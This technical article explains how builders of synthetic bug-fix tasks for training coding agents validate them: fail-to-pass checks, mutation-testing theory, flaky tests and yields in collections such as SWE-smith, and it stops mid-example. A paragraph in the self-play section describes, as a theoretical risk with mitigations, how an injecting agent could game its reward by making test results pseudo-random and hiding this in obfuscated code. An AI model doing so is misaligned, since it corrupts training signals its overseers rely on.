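# Validity checks for synthetic bug-fix tasks: detecting the injected bug and confirming that it can be repaired

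## What a synthetic bug-fix task contains

A synthetic bug-fix task is a programming exercise for an AI agent, a language model that can open files, run commands and edit code over many steps. A builder takes working software, damages it on purpose, and asks the agent to repair it. The repair counts if it passes the tests. AI companies and university groups produce these tasks in bulk, mostly to train agents and sometimes to measure them. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, reports about 800,000 such tasks in more than nine programming languages.

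Nobody can read that many tasks by hand, so builders rely on automatic checks to throw out the bad ones. Whether a task is any good comes down to three questions:

- Do the tests detect the bug?
- Do the description and the remaining code determine what a correct fix has to do?
- Do the tests accept only correct fixes?

Almost every builder checks whether a task's tests detect the injected bug, but a task with a vague description or lax tests can still pass this check.

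### The parts of a task

The repository contains the source code and existing tests of a project, typically an open-source library. The runnable environment is a container, which packages the project with everything it depends on so that the tests run the same way on any machine. The injected change is a patch, a file that lists which lines to remove and which to add. The task statement is the text the agent receives, usually written like a bug report. Hidden tests grade the agent's patch, and the agent does not see them while it works.

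The last part is the reference fix, also called the gold patch, which is the repair that the builder considers correct. Nobody has to write one for an injected bug, because undoing the injection restores the original code. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), a public collection of about 50,000 tasks, stores only the patch that introduces the bug and uses its reversal as the solution.

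The tests that grade a patch fall into two groups. A fail-to-pass test fails on the buggy code and passes on the reference fix, so it represents the fault that the agent has to repair. A pass-to-pass test passes on both and guards against new damage. The agent's patch succeeds only if every test in both groups passes. (Some papers look at the same tests from the injection side, where a working test starts to fail, and call them pass-to-fail.)

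A function small enough to check by hand shows the difference. It computes how many pages a list needs:

```python
def page_count(items, size):
    return max(1, (items + size - 1) // size)
```

The operator `//` divides and rounds down. Adding `size - 1` beforehand turns that into rounding up, and `max` ensures at least one page even for an empty list. Suppose the project has two tests, `page_count(10, 5) == 2` and `page_count(11, 5) == 3`, and a builder injects this bug:

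```python
def page_count(items, size):
    return max(1, items // size)
```

| Test | Original code | Buggy code | Kind of test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `page_count(10, 5) == 2` | 14 // 5 = 2, passes | 10 // 5 = 2, passes | pass-to-pass |
| `page_count(11, 5) == 3` | 15 // 5 = 3, passes | 11 // 5 = 2, fails | fail-to-pass |

The buggy version drops the last, partly filled page. Ten items fill two pages exactly, so only the test with eleven items fails.

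### Synthetic and mined tasks

The format is older than the practice of injecting bugs. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) took its tasks from the history of 12 popular Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. Users there report problems in written "issues", and developers propose code changes to resolve them in "pull requests". If a pull request also changes the project's tests, it contains most of what a task needs. Jimenez and colleagues restored each project to its state before the change, gave the model the issue text, and graded its patch with the developer's tests. A task of this kind is called a mined task.

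Mining pull requests for tasks discards most of them. Jimenez and colleagues collected 93,139 pull requests, but only 11,407 were merged, resolved an issue and changed the tests. After they installed each project and ran the tests, 2,294 tasks were left. Mining also yields new tasks only as fast as developers report and fix real problems, which *SWE-at-Scale* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives as a reason for synthesis.

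In SWE-smith, Yang and colleagues reversed the older procedure by first getting one version of each project running and then creating hundreds of bugs in it. They covered 128 projects with about 20 hours of one person's labour and about $1,360. The shared environments take up 295 gigabytes. Yang and colleagues estimate that the older method, which uses a separate environment for every task, would need 50 to 150 terabytes for the same number of tasks.

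Bugs can be introduced in many ways. Yang and colleagues asked a language model to add a logical error to a function, or deleted the function's body and had a model rewrite it from the signature and documentation, so that any bug was unintentional. They also used a program that makes mechanical edits, such as removing a loop or changing an operator, and had a model undo old pull requests in the current code. Chen and colleagues trained a model to introduce bugs by reversing 13,407 real fixes, so that each one became an example of how to turn correct code into buggy code. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a more drastic method, in which one agent removes an entire feature along with its tests and another agent has to rebuild the feature.

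Synthetic and mined tasks look alike to the agent, but their parts have different origins:

| Part | Mined task | Synthetic task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buggy code | The project as it stood before a real fix | Working code plus an injected change |
| Task statement | An issue that people wrote before the fix existed | Usually text that a model writes after the injection |
| Fail-to-pass tests | Tests from the pull request that made the fix | Usually tests the project already had |
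| Reference fix | The code changes in the pull request | The reversal of the injection |

The origin of the statement and the tests matters most here, because much of the strongest evidence about task quality comes from mined tasks. In a mined task, the person who files the issue does not know what the fix will be and may leave out something that the tests later require. In SWE-smith and SWE-at-Scale, the model that writes the statement is given the injected change, the code of a failing test and that test's output. It can therefore mention every detail that the tests check, but it can also give away the answer or describe the symptom so vaguely that those details are missing.

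Mined and injected tasks differ in their tests, and the effect of this difference is harder to predict. A developer who fixes a real bug usually writes a test for it, while an injected bug is checked only by the project's existing tests, which were written for other purposes. A result about mined tasks may therefore hold equally, more weakly, or more strongly for injected bugs, depending on which part of the task produced it.

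Builders of synthetic tasks also disagree about how much of the tests to hide. In SWE-smith the failing tests stay in the repository, where the agent can find and run them. The Qwen team removes the test files that expose the bug so that the agent does not learn to take a shortcut. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the repairing agent test code instead of a written bug report. The agent that injects a bug also writes a patch that deletes or weakens the tests that would reveal it, and the repairing agent receives the reverse of that patch as its specification. Wei and colleagues chose this partly because it is hard to judge the quality of free-form text automatically. The agent has much less room for misunderstanding because it can read what the tests require, but a patch that satisfies those tests can still be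 wrong elsewhere.

An experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests a reason to keep tests out of the task statement. They trained one small model on tasks with ordinary model-written bug reports and another on tasks whose statement was the code and output of a failing test. Across 500 benchmark tasks, the first model tried to reproduce the bug in 379 runs and the second in 127. The two models solved nearly the same share of tasks (7.7 and 7.3 percent, a difference well within the error), so the experiment is better evidence of an effect on how a model works than on how many tasks it solves.

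### From tasks to training data

A builder can use a task to train a model by imitation or by reinforcement learning. For imitation, a strong agent attempts the tasks, the builder keeps the attempts whose patches pass the tests, and a weaker model learns to reproduce them step by step. Yang and colleagues ran 17,906 attempts, mostly with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and about 36 percent succeeded. They trained a model on 5,016 of the successful attempts.

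In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts instead of copying a teacher's, and training makes the choices that led to reward more likely. The reward is usually 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise. Wei and colleagues trained this way on injected bugs, using a single model to create and repair them. Reflection used reinforcement learning on a mixture of mined tasks and removed features.

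In both imitation learning and reinforcement learning, the tests label the data. If they pass a bad patch, the model learns from a bad example. If they fail a good patch, imitation learning loses that example, and reinforcement learning treats it as a failure.

### What the usual admission check establishes

Before adding a task to a collection, builders run the tests twice, once on the buggy code and once with the reference fix applied. They keep the task if at least one test goes from failing to passing. The `page_count` task meets this condition because the test with eleven items fails on the buggy code and passes when the original line is restored.

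This shows that the bug can be detected, since some test distinguishes the buggy code from the reference fix. Running the tests on the fixed code is informative for a mined task, because the builder has had to reconstruct an old version of the project and cannot be sure that the developer's fix works there. It adds much less for an injected bug, because the fixed code is the original code, which passed those tests before the injection.

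The Qwen team keeps an injected bug only if existing tests fail and reverting the patch resolves the failure. In its report, the team describes this as guaranteeing that each task is "both meaningful and tractable", which is too strong. The check shows that the builder has a passing patch, not that an agent given only the statement and the damaged code could work out what the tests require. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* that, for mined tasks, the check establishes that the reward is attainable, but not that every correct fix receives it or that incorrect fixes don't. Their argument depends only on the check running one buggy version and one fixed version, so it also applies to injected bugs.

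Zhang and colleagues call a patch correct if it resolves the problem as the statement describes it and breaks no existing behaviour. The tests can then be right or wrong about a patch in four ways:

| | Tests pass | Tests fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patch is correct | Correctly accepted | **False negative** |
| Patch is wrong | **False positive** | Correctly rejected |

"Positive" means that a patch passes the tests, so a false positive is a wrong patch that passes and a false negative is a correct patch that fails. The reference fix belongs in the top left cell and the unrepaired code in the bottom right. The admission check covers only these two versions of the code.

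A false negative typically arises when the tests require something that neither the statement nor the code reveals. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from a mined task in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The issue reports that the library ignores an argument called `copy`. The hidden test requires a warning that the argument is deprecated, in the exact wording that the developers had settled on in a discussion the agent cannot read. An agent that made `copy` work as the user expected would fail. An injected bug could cause the same problem if it deleted a warning from working code, the statement paraphrased the message, and the old test still required the exact wording.

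Jimenez and colleagues dropped tasks whose tests call a function or class that the developer's fix had introduced, since nobody could guess its name from the issue. Injecting a bug inside an existing function should rarely cause this problem, because the function's name is still in the code. Removing a whole feature does cause it, unless the task statement specifies the names or the tests don't depend on them.

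False positives come from gaps in the tests. Zhang and colleagues describe a patch to pandas, a data-analysis library, that passed every original test but ignored an argument called `into`. A short script that used the argument exposed the error. This task was also mined, but the gap was in the project's test coverage. Injected bugs depend on the same kind of test suite, usually without any new tests written for the task.

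Reflection's procedure checks for ambiguity and weak tests separately. After a task passes the before-and-after run, one automated judge looks for reasonable implementations that the tests would reject, and another looks for incomplete or incorrect implementations that the tests would accept. The procedure discards any task with either fault.

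## Checking that existing tests detect the injected bug

For an injected bug, the admission check can begin with the working code: a builder runs the tests, applies the change and keeps it if a test that passed before now fails. As a short program:

```python
def check(clean_code, change, tests):
    passing = {t for t in tests if passes(t, clean_code)}
    buggy_code = apply(change, clean_code)
    broken = {t for t in passing if not passes(t, buggy_code)}
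    if not broken:
        return None                     # discard the change
    return broken, passing - broken     # fail-to-pass, pass-to-pass
```

The first run is necessary because even healthy projects have failing tests. A test that fails on the clean code can't show that a change broke anything, so it belongs in neither group. Yang and colleagues admit a project to SWE-smith only if more than 80 percent of its tests pass at the start. According to SWE-smith's documentation, the validation program tests the original code first and then each candidate bug in turn. For the web framework Flask, Yang and colleagues needed only 14 minutes to check 402 candidates, of which they kept 267.

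They also discard any bug that makes the test run take longer than two minutes. Some limit is necessary because a damaged loop may never end, and *Mutation Testing Optimisations using the Clang Front-end* (2022) describes time limits as the usual remedy. But a program that hangs is clearly broken, so this rule also discards some real bugs.

The basic check accepts a failure in any test. *SWE-growth* (2026) describes a stricter check that names the target tests in advance. These tests must pass on the clean project and fail once the patch that injects the bug is applied. The patch must also respect limits on what it may edit, and a second list of tests must keep passing. The stricter check rejects a change that breaks the whole project, which the basic check would accept.

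The check doesn't require that people wrote the project. In *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments* (2025), Zhu, Gandhi and Neubig have models write entire projects with their tests, then have an agent inject a bug, and treat a failing test as proof that the injection worked. (When the injecting agent also assembles the tests, as in the self-play of Wei and colleagues, the builder needs further checks.)

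### How a bug escapes the tests

Software testers use the same procedure to find out how good a program's tests are. DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward proposed this method, called mutation testing, in 1978; Cummings (2019) summarises their paper in *Development and Analysis of Mutation Testing*. Testers plant small errors in a program and call each altered version a mutant. A test that fails on a mutant "kills" it. A mutant that survives may reveal a gap in the tests, which the tester tries to close by writing another test. A builder of synthetic tasks usually discards the surviving mutant instead and leaves the tests unchanged.

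Mutation testing assumes that tests good enough to catch simple errors will also catch most complex ones, a conjecture called the coupling effect. It also assumes that competent programmers write programs that are close to correct even when they contain errors, as Budd, DeMillo and colleagues set out in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*. Together, these assumptions make small planted errors a reasonable way to evaluate a test suite. They give less support for using the same errors as repair exercises, because an error that is easy to catch may also be trivial to fix.

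Later theory breaks detection into steps. Richardson and Thompson (1987), in *An analysis of test data selection criteria using the RELAY model*, pointed out that a fault can run without producing an error, and that later computation can mask an error that did occur. Du, Palepu and Jones (2024), in *Leveraging Propagated Infection to Crossfire Mutants*, list four conditions, all of which have to hold for the same test:

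1. The test runs the changed code.
2. The change makes some value in the program wrong.
3. The wrong value, or something computed from it, gets back to the test.
4. The test has an assertion (a statement of what the result should be) that examines it.

A crash is the exception to the last condition, since it fails the test without any assertion.

The `page_count` function shows how each condition can fail. The original line is `max(1, (items + size - 1) // size)` and the bug replaces it with `max(1, items // size)`, which loses a partly filled last page. Suppose the project also has a function that decides whether to show a "next" button:

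```python
def has_next(page, items, size):
    return page < page_count(items, size)
```

Each row below is a project with only that one test. The bug escapes in all four.

| The only test | Original code | Buggy code | What goes wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A test of some other function | passes | passes | The test never runs `page_count` |
| `page_count(10, 5) == 2` | returns 2 | returns 2 | The result is right for this input |
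| `has_next(1, 11, 5) == True` | 1 < 3 is true | 1 < 2 is true | The comparison hides the wrong page count |
| `page_count(11, 5) > 0` | 3 > 0 is true | 2 > 0 is true | The assertion is too loose |

The second row is the easiest to overlook, because a tool that measures which lines the tests run would report `page_count` as fully covered. (Strictly, one intermediate value does differ: the program divides 10 by 5 instead of 14 by 5. Both divisions give 2, so the difference is gone before the function returns.)

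Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues (2019), in *Suggestions on Test Suite Improvements with Automatic Infection and Propagation Analysis*, counted how often each of the last three conditions fails. They deleted the body of one method at a time in 15 Java projects, putting in a fixed return value where the method had to return something. They studied 312 deletions that no test caught, although at least one test ran the method. In 114 cases, they found no difference when the method returned. In 115, they found a difference, but it disappeared before it reached the test. In the other 83, the difference reached the test, but no assertion checked it.

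A project can lose a whole method without any test failing, but Vera-Pérez and colleagues selected deletions that the tests had missed, so their counts don't show how often tests miss a bug. Du and colleagues made 46,958 small mechanical edits to code that the tests run in ten Java projects, and the tests missed 13,484 of them (29 percent). For 5,504 of the missed edits, the error had reached at least one existing test, so one more assertion there would have caught it. The share of missed edits that could be caught this way ranged from 19 to 84 percent across projects.

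Both experiments used deliberate edits to working code, so their results apply more directly to injected bugs than evidence from mined tasks does. The results apply best to mechanical edits, and it is less clear how often tests miss model-written bugs in the code they run. The rates for Python may also differ from those for Java.

### Changes that no test can detect

Some edits survive because there is nothing to find. This version of `page_count` looks different from the original:

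```python
def page_count(items, size):
    return max(1, -(-items // size))
```

Python's `//` rounds down, which for a negative number means away from zero. So `-11 // 5` is -3, and the outer minus sign turns it into 3. The result matches the original for every whole number of items and every positive whole page size. This is an equivalent change, meaning that it alters the code but not its behaviour, so no test of that behaviour can detect it.

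Equivalence depends on the language and the permitted inputs. Java rounds integer division towards zero, so the same trick there would give two pages for 11 items, which reproduces the injected bug.

If the project's only test is `page_count(10, 5) == 2`, both the buggy version and the equivalent one pass, so the check can't distinguish them. Discarding the buggy version loses a usable task that better tests would have kept, but discarding the equivalent version loses nothing, because no test could tell it from the original code. No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave alike.

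One of SWE-smith's mechanical edits shuffles the order of the methods in a class, and it made a test fail in only 47 of 2,504 classes. Shuffling usually produces an equivalent change, because Python finds a method by its name and the order rarely matters. An edit that swaps the two sides of an operator made a test fail only 23 percent of the time, probably because swapping the sides of an addition or an equality test often changes nothing.

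### Yields in SWE-smith

Builders call the share of proposed bugs that make at least one previously passing test fail the yield. Yang and colleagues report it for each of their methods:

| Method | Candidates | Kept | Yield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Combine bugs that already passed the check | 10,416 | 10,092 | 96.9% |
| Model modifies a function or class to add a bug | 31,950 | 17,887 | 56.0% |
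| Program makes a mechanical edit | 38,866 | 15,641 | 40.2% |
| Model rewrites a function without seeing the original | 11,908 | 4,173 | 35.0% |
| Model reverses an old pull request | 6,934 | 2,344 | 33.8% |
| All methods | 100,074 | 50,137 | 50.1% |

The first row is not comparable with the others because combined bugs are made only from model-written and mechanical bugs that have already passed the check. Yang and colleagues take several of these from the same file or neighbouring files and merge them into one patch. Each bug is known to break a test, so the merged patch should usually break one too. They don't explain why 324 combinations failed, but two bugs can cancel each other out in a test, or a combined bug can exceed the time limit. Without the combined bugs, the overall yield falls from 50.1 to 44.7 percent, and the lower figure is a better estimate for new bugs.

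The gap in yield between modified and rewritten functions comes largely from the instructions. For a modification, the model receives the working code, a request for a subtle logical bug that breaks existing tests, and three suggestions picked at random from a list, such as shifting a loop boundary by one or hiding an error. For a rewrite, the model is told only to implement the function properly, and if it succeeds, there is no bug. A better model should therefore have a lower yield at rewriting, all else equal.

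Yang and colleagues use 13 types of mechanical edit. They skip very simple functions, such as those that only return a stored value, by requiring a minimum number of loops, conditions and comparisons. Swapping the two branches of an if/else statement had the highest yield, at 49 percent.

Reversing a pull request is the only method in the table that starts from real development. Yang and colleagues first tried to undo old changes automatically, but most attempts failed because the surrounding lines had moved since. They then had a model rewrite each affected file so that it no longer contained the change. (The running text of their paper gives a yield of 13.18 percent for this method, but the counts in its tables give 33.8.)

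A separate trial suggests that the tests limit this method more than the model does. Yang and colleagues applied it to 100 tasks mined from the web framework Django, all from pull requests that had changed the tests, and recovered 92. In 84 cases the reversal broke exactly the same tests as the original task, and in the other eight it broke some of them, because the project had since removed the rest. Ordinary pull requests need not change any tests, and some don't change behaviour. The trial covers a single project, but the difference between 92 and 34 percent is large.

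Yield matters to a builder mainly because it affects cost. Reversed pull requests cost an average of 5.53 cents per candidate to generate, or about 16 cents for each one that passes the check. A modified function that passes costs less than one cent, and mechanical edits don't need a model.

### Yields in other collections

The team behind SWE-bench has extended SWE-smith's mechanical edits to JavaScript. It generated 35,697 changes in 74 projects and kept 6,099, or 17 percent, compared with 40 percent for mechanical edits in Python. Most of this gap arises because 40 of the projects contributed nothing, which has little to do with the bugs themselves. The team says that its software failed to read the test output in half of these projects, and that the other half had too few candidates to be worth validating. The yield in the other 34 projects was 31 percent.

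The share of changes kept varies widely between projects, even within that group. It was 63 percent (845 of 1,346) for the mathematics library mathjs, which has a lot of arithmetic and thorough tests, and 3 percent (45 of 1,590) for the audiobook server audiobookshelf. Among the Python projects in SWE-smith, ten had yields below 25 percent and 27 had yields above 75 percent. Yang and colleagues observe that projects with lower test coverage generally had lower yields.

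*SWE-Synth* (Pham, Phan and colleagues, 2025) creates all its bugs by having a model rewrite either a single function or every method in a class. It generated 21,804 variants from seven Python projects and kept 9,459 (43 percent), discarding those that passed every test or didn't compile. In one example, from the data-validation library pydantic, the model made a mistake that a programmer could easily make. It replaced the original function for encoding data with a standard Python function that does almost the same thing, and a test failed because the output was slightly different.

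The 43 percent is close to SWE-smith's 35 percent for rewriting, but Pham and colleagues partly chose their targets for good coverage. For some of the variants they picked every function with equal probability. For the others they made the probability proportional to the number of tests that run the function:

P(c) = deg(c) / Σ deg(cᵢ)

Here deg(c) is the number of tests that run function c, and the sum is over all functions in the project. A function that 40 tests run is 20 times as likely to be chosen as one that two tests run. A function that no test runs is never chosen, which avoids wasting attempts on code where no bug could pass the check. About 41 percent of the variants they kept came from this method.

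The figures for SWE-at-Scale look much higher, but they count the share of target files that yielded a usable bug within five attempts. A method that succeeded half the time on each independent attempt would reach 97 percent on this measure. Chen and colleagues trained one model to write bug-inducing patches directly, and another to describe the bug in words for a separate model to implement. (The separate model receives ordinary editing instructions that don't mention that the result is meant to be a bug.) They report "usability" rates of 72.6 percent for the first system and 94.0 percent for the second. However, their usability rate also requires a person to judge the bug non-trivial, which SWE-smith's yield does not.

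Another of their experiments comes closer to measuring yield. They drew 200 patches from the first system for each of 50 files, and 4,749 of the 10,000 (47 percent) were usable. SWE-smith's method of modifying functions, run with a different model under otherwise the same conditions, reached 44 percent. By this measure, training a model on real fixes hardly raised the share of usable bugs. The difference in variety was larger, with 88 percent of the usable patches distinct, against 62 percent for the SWE-smith method.

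### Which bugs pass the check

The bugs that pass this check are a biased sample of those the builder proposed, because bugs in well-tested code pass more often than bugs elsewhere. Some builders strengthen this bias on purpose. For example, the injecting agent in *SWE-Hub* (2026) starts by looking for code that the tests exercise and that other parts of the project depend on. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check may discard realistic bugs that the available tests don't cover.

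The experiments on Java suggest which bugs this check tends to exclude. Of the 312 undetected deletions that Vera-Pérez and colleagues studied, 129 were in methods that return true or false. Often the tests produced only one of the two answers, so a method that always gave that answer passed. Tests also commonly missed deletions in code that rejects invalid input, because they never supplied any. Errors were also more likely to go undetected when many function calls lay between the changed method and the test. If Python projects have similar gaps, synthetic collections will contain too few bugs in input validation, error handling and code deep inside a project, where agents will also have to fix bugs in practice.

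Existing tests are also more likely to detect bugs with large effects. A bug that changes many results is more likely to change one that a test checks, and a bug that crashes the program can fail a test without an assertion. In SWE-smith, the median number of tests broken is 15 for combined bugs, seven for mechanical edits, four for model-written bugs and three for reversed pull requests. In this collection, the bugs closest to real development therefore typically break the fewest tests.

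Writing worse bugs can raise the yield. For example, deleting a bracket from a file that every test imports makes every test fail. Bugs like this would bring the yield close to 100 percent, but the tasks would be worthless because the error message points to the missing bracket. Yang and colleagues therefore tell the model not to introduce syntax errors, and Chen and colleagues reject patches that only replace code with an empty placeholder. Both rules supplement the check for failing tests, which would accept such bugs.

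Realism has to be measured separately. Pham and colleagues showed 11 people with Python experience a mixture of real and synthetic bugs, and 55 percent of their 377 judgements were correct, only slightly better than guessing. Chen and colleagues had three engineers compare each synthetic bug with a real one from the same context and choose the one they were more likely to encounter at work. The engineers chose the synthetic bug 55.9 percent of the time when it came from the system that writes patches directly, and 61.2 percent of the time when it came from the system that first describes the bug in words.

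Their comparison also includes the method of *BugPilot* (2025), in which an agent tries to add a new feature without breaking anything, and the builder keeps the result if an existing test fails. These bugs are accidental, like most real ones, and the engineers rated them as highly realistic. But the method produced usable bugs much less often than the others, because a competent agent usually doesn't break anything. It also used about 2.3 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) per task, compared with 17,000 for SWE-at-Scale's direct method.

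Yield also doesn't predict difficulty. Chen and colleagues found almost the same usability rate for their best rewriting setup (72.2 percent) and their direct system (72.6 percent). Yet the solve rates of four agents ranged from 25 to 73 percent on rewritten functions and from 32 to 48 percent on the direct system's bugs. The system with the highest usability rate, 94.0 percent, produced the tasks that agents solved least often, at 17 to 37 percent. In SWE-smith, model modification had the highest yield for fresh bugs but gave the weakest training results. A low solve rate may reflect difficulty, but agents also fail when a task statement is too vague or the tests reject correct fixes.

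## Checking that the failures are repeatable and caused by the bug

The basic check runs the tests once on the working code and once on the changed code, and counts any new failure as caused by the change. But a test can newly fail for other reasons, and some failures caused by the change are useless as repair exercises.

Some tests are "flaky", meaning they can pass on one run and fail on the next with no change to the code. If a flaky test happens to pass on the working code and fail after the edit, the builder accepts an edit that broke nothing as a bug. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) found flaky tests in 34 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task selection from SWE-bench. In 30 of these, the verdict varied even for the reference fix. These are mined tasks, but the problem should carry over to injected bugs, which rely on the same kind of project tests.

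The environment can also distort test results. A missing dependency makes tests fail whatever the code does. In compiled languages such as C++, tests run the old version of the program unless it is rebuilt after every edit. An old build would hide an injected bug during the admission check, and could later make a correct repair appear to fail. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 32,079 mined tasks in 20 languages, therefore adds an explicit rebuild step after each patch.

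Even when the tests run properly, the builder's software can misread their output. In Scala, for example, the order and names of the tests in the printed output can change between runs. Badertdinov and colleagues prefer structured report files where the test tool can produce them. For each project, they also have a model write a parser that turns the output into a list of passed and failed tests. If the parser can't handle some of the logs, the model rewrites it up to five times.

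An edit that stops the program from loading, such as the deleted bracket described earlier, makes the tests fail every time, but the failures are unrelated to what the tests check.

*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports how often some of these problems occurred in a rerun of 21,099 mined tasks from three public collections. The researchers couldn't measure 583 of the tasks reliably. In 321 cases the tests didn't run or the test tool couldn't load them, in 193 the sandbox failed, and in 69 the reference fix failed its own test suite. They counted these separately from defective tasks, because a known good fix that fails more often means that the builder has misread the tests. In another 1,652 tasks, the reference fix didn't pass the tests meant to define the task. This should be much rarer for injected bugs, whose reference fix is code that has just passed the tests. Sandbox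 failures and tests that don't load should be about as common as in mined tasks.

### Repeating the runs

The obvious remedy for flaky tests is to run them again. Suppose a test fails at random on 10 percent of runs, on any version of the code. If each version is run once, the test passes on the clean code and fails on the changed code with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so this test alone gives a harmless edit a 9 percent chance of being accepted as a bug. SWE-smith runs the clean code once and then tries hundreds of edits. If the flaky test passes on that first run, about one harmless edit in ten will seem to break it.

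Repeated runs expose the instability, but not as quickly as one might expect. The same test passes five runs in a row with probability 0.9⁵ = 0.59. It takes 29 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it fail at least once. How much this matters depends on which group of tests it ends up in. The table gives the probability of each mistake if the builder requires the same result on every run of a version:

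| Runs of each version | Flaky test looks fail-to-pass | Flaky test looks pass-to-pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9% | 81% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 66% |
| 3 | 0.07% | 53% |
| 5 | 0.0006% | 35% |

If a flaky test fails one run in ten, two or three runs are enough to keep it from being mistaken for evidence of a bug. But it will often pass all of those runs and stay in the pass-to-pass group, where it causes false negatives by rejecting one correct repair in ten. Ten independent tests like it would reject 65 percent of correct repairs. A few repetitions therefore protect the fail-to-pass group much better than the pass-to-pass group.

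Badertdinov and colleagues run each task three times and discard it if any test result changes. Brown and colleagues keep flaky tasks, but run the tests 11 times for each patch and take the majority verdict. If a task has one flaky test that fails 10 percent of the time, this method would reject a correct patch about three times in 10,000. But every attempt needs the extra runs, which adds up to a lot of computation in reinforcement learning.

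These calculations assume that each run is an independent draw, but reruns on one machine share the same software and load, and often the same test order. *A Systematic Evaluation of Environmental Flakiness in JavaScript Tests* (2026) identified 28 tests whose results depended on the operating system, the Node.js version or the browser. A test like this can pass every time on the builder's machine and fail elsewhere. Running everything in the same container removes many of these differences, but not differences in hardware or load. Brown and colleagues mention a task from the astronomy library astropy that was flaky only on some machines, so the developers of SWE-bench could reproduce the problem but Brown's group couldn't.

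No number of passes proves that a test is stable. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) reports on 10,000 runs for each of 23 releases of the quantum-computing library Qiskit Terra, and notes that even this many runs may miss rare flaky tests. The runs also kept the test order fixed, so they couldn't reveal tests that fail only in a different order.

### How a set of 501 real bugs shrank to 75

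Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, applied a repeated-run control to BugsInPy, a public collection of real bugs from Python projects. The tests that reveal each bug had to fail on the buggy version and pass on the fixed version, twice each. Ye and colleagues took the results from events that the test tool recorded, which avoids misreading printed text. They started with 501 bugs and ended with 75:

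| Reason for exclusion | Bugs |
| --- | --- |
| The project uses native (compiled) extensions | 209 |
| The fix links to no public issue | 129 |
| The environment failed | 49 |
| The tests failed the before-and-after control | 16 |
| The bug had served in development or earlier work | 10 |
| The issue text contained a line of the fix | 6 |
| The initial prompt was too long | 6 |
| The issue text was too long | 1 |

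The first, third and fourth rows account for 274 bugs, more than half the collection. If Ye and colleagues applied the technical exclusions first, the control rejected only 16 of the remaining 243 bugs, or about 7 percent.

The losses would be different for injected bugs. A missing issue doesn't matter, because a model writes the task statement. Compiled extensions and broken environments usually rule out a whole project before the builder injects any bugs. The control would probably reject fewer bugs too, since the fixed version is known to work, but it would still catch a flaky test that failed once by chance.

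A test can give the same result every time and still check something irrelevant. Ye and colleagues also ran full test suites on patches that had passed the bug-revealing tests. They counted another test as broken only if it had passed twice on the fixed version. In the code formatter black, many of the broken tests check whether black's own source file follows its formatting rules. These tests are repeatable, but they can reject a repair that behaves correctly. Some tests in the progress-bar library tqdm measure timing, so two passing runs may not be enough to establish that they are repeatable. Tasks made by injecting bugs into these projects would use the same tests.

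### The checks in Self-play SWE-RL

The self-play system of Wei and colleagues needs more checks than most because the injecting agent starts with nothing but a container holding a project and its dependencies. The agent has to find the tests, work out how to run them and write its own parser. A mistake in any of these steps could create a bug that exists only in the reported results. The agent submits five files, and software then checks them by running the project:

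| File | What Wei and colleagues require |
| --- | --- |
| List of test files | Every file exists in the original project, and the list covers every test file that the agent later weakens |
| Parser | It reliably converts the test output into "passed" or "failed" for each named test |
| Test script | On the original code, it produces more than a set minimum of passing tests |
| Bug patch | It changes a minimum number of files, makes a minimum number of passing tests fail, and contains no unnecessary file |
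| Test-weakening patch | It makes some of the failing tests pass while the bug is still there |

The order matters because later checks use the results of earlier ones. A parser that reports every test as failed would make any edit look like a bug, but the system would reject it because it would find no passing tests on the original code. The minimum number of changed files is meant to exclude trivial bugs. When Wei and colleagues asked for bugs without further guidance, the model tended to make superficial one-line changes.

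The test-weakening patch imitates a bug that escaped because nobody had written the right test. For example, the earlier `page_count` bug drops a partly filled last page, so the test `page_count(11, 5) == 3` fails. The agent could weaken this test to `page_count(11, 5) > 0`, which the buggy code passes. The repairing agent's specification is the reverse of that edit, which restores the strict test. If the weakening patch made no failing test pass, the repairing agent would learn little from the reversal about what to repair.

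Other requirements appear only in the instructions to the injecting agent. The agent should keep the test run under 90 seconds, leave out tests that already fail on the original code, and avoid syntax errors that make every test fail. None of the listed checks requires running the tests more than once. Leaving out tests that fail on the original code removes only those flaky tests that happen to fail at that moment.

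A capable injecting agent might also learn to exploit unstable tests, because its reward favours bugs that the repairing agent solves only some of the time. Wei and colleagues point out that a test that fails at random would earn this reward without posing any real problem. Repeated runs would expose such a test, but the agent could instead calculate the result from the text of the code. The same patch would then always get the same verdict, while each new patch would pass or fail effectively at random. The agent could add an exception so that the original code always passes. Keeping the tests fixed doesn't rule this out completely, because the agent could hide the same mechanism in the program and obfuscate the code around it. Wei and colleagues present this strategy as theoretical. To make it less likely, they recommend basing the bugs on large and varied real projects and keeping the injecting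 agent close to its initial instructions.

### Inverse mutation testing

A bug patch that covers several files may contain edits that have nothing to do with the failing tests. Wei and colleagues look for these with a procedure that they call inverse mutation testing:

1. Apply the complete bug and record which tests fail.
2. Restore one changed file to its original version and leave the rest of the bug in place.
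3. Run the original tests, without the weakening patch. The file counts as necessary if at least one of the recorded failures now passes.
4. Return to the complete bug and repeat the procedure for each of the other changed files.
5. Reject the whole bug if any file was unnecessary.

Mutation testing ordinarily adds a fault to working code to see whether a test fails. It can also be done in reverse, by removing part of a fault from broken code to see whether a failing test then passes.

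Suppose a bug changes two files. In `paging.py` it drops the last page, and in `summary.py` it prints the page size where the number of items should be:

```python
# paging.py
def page_count(items, size):
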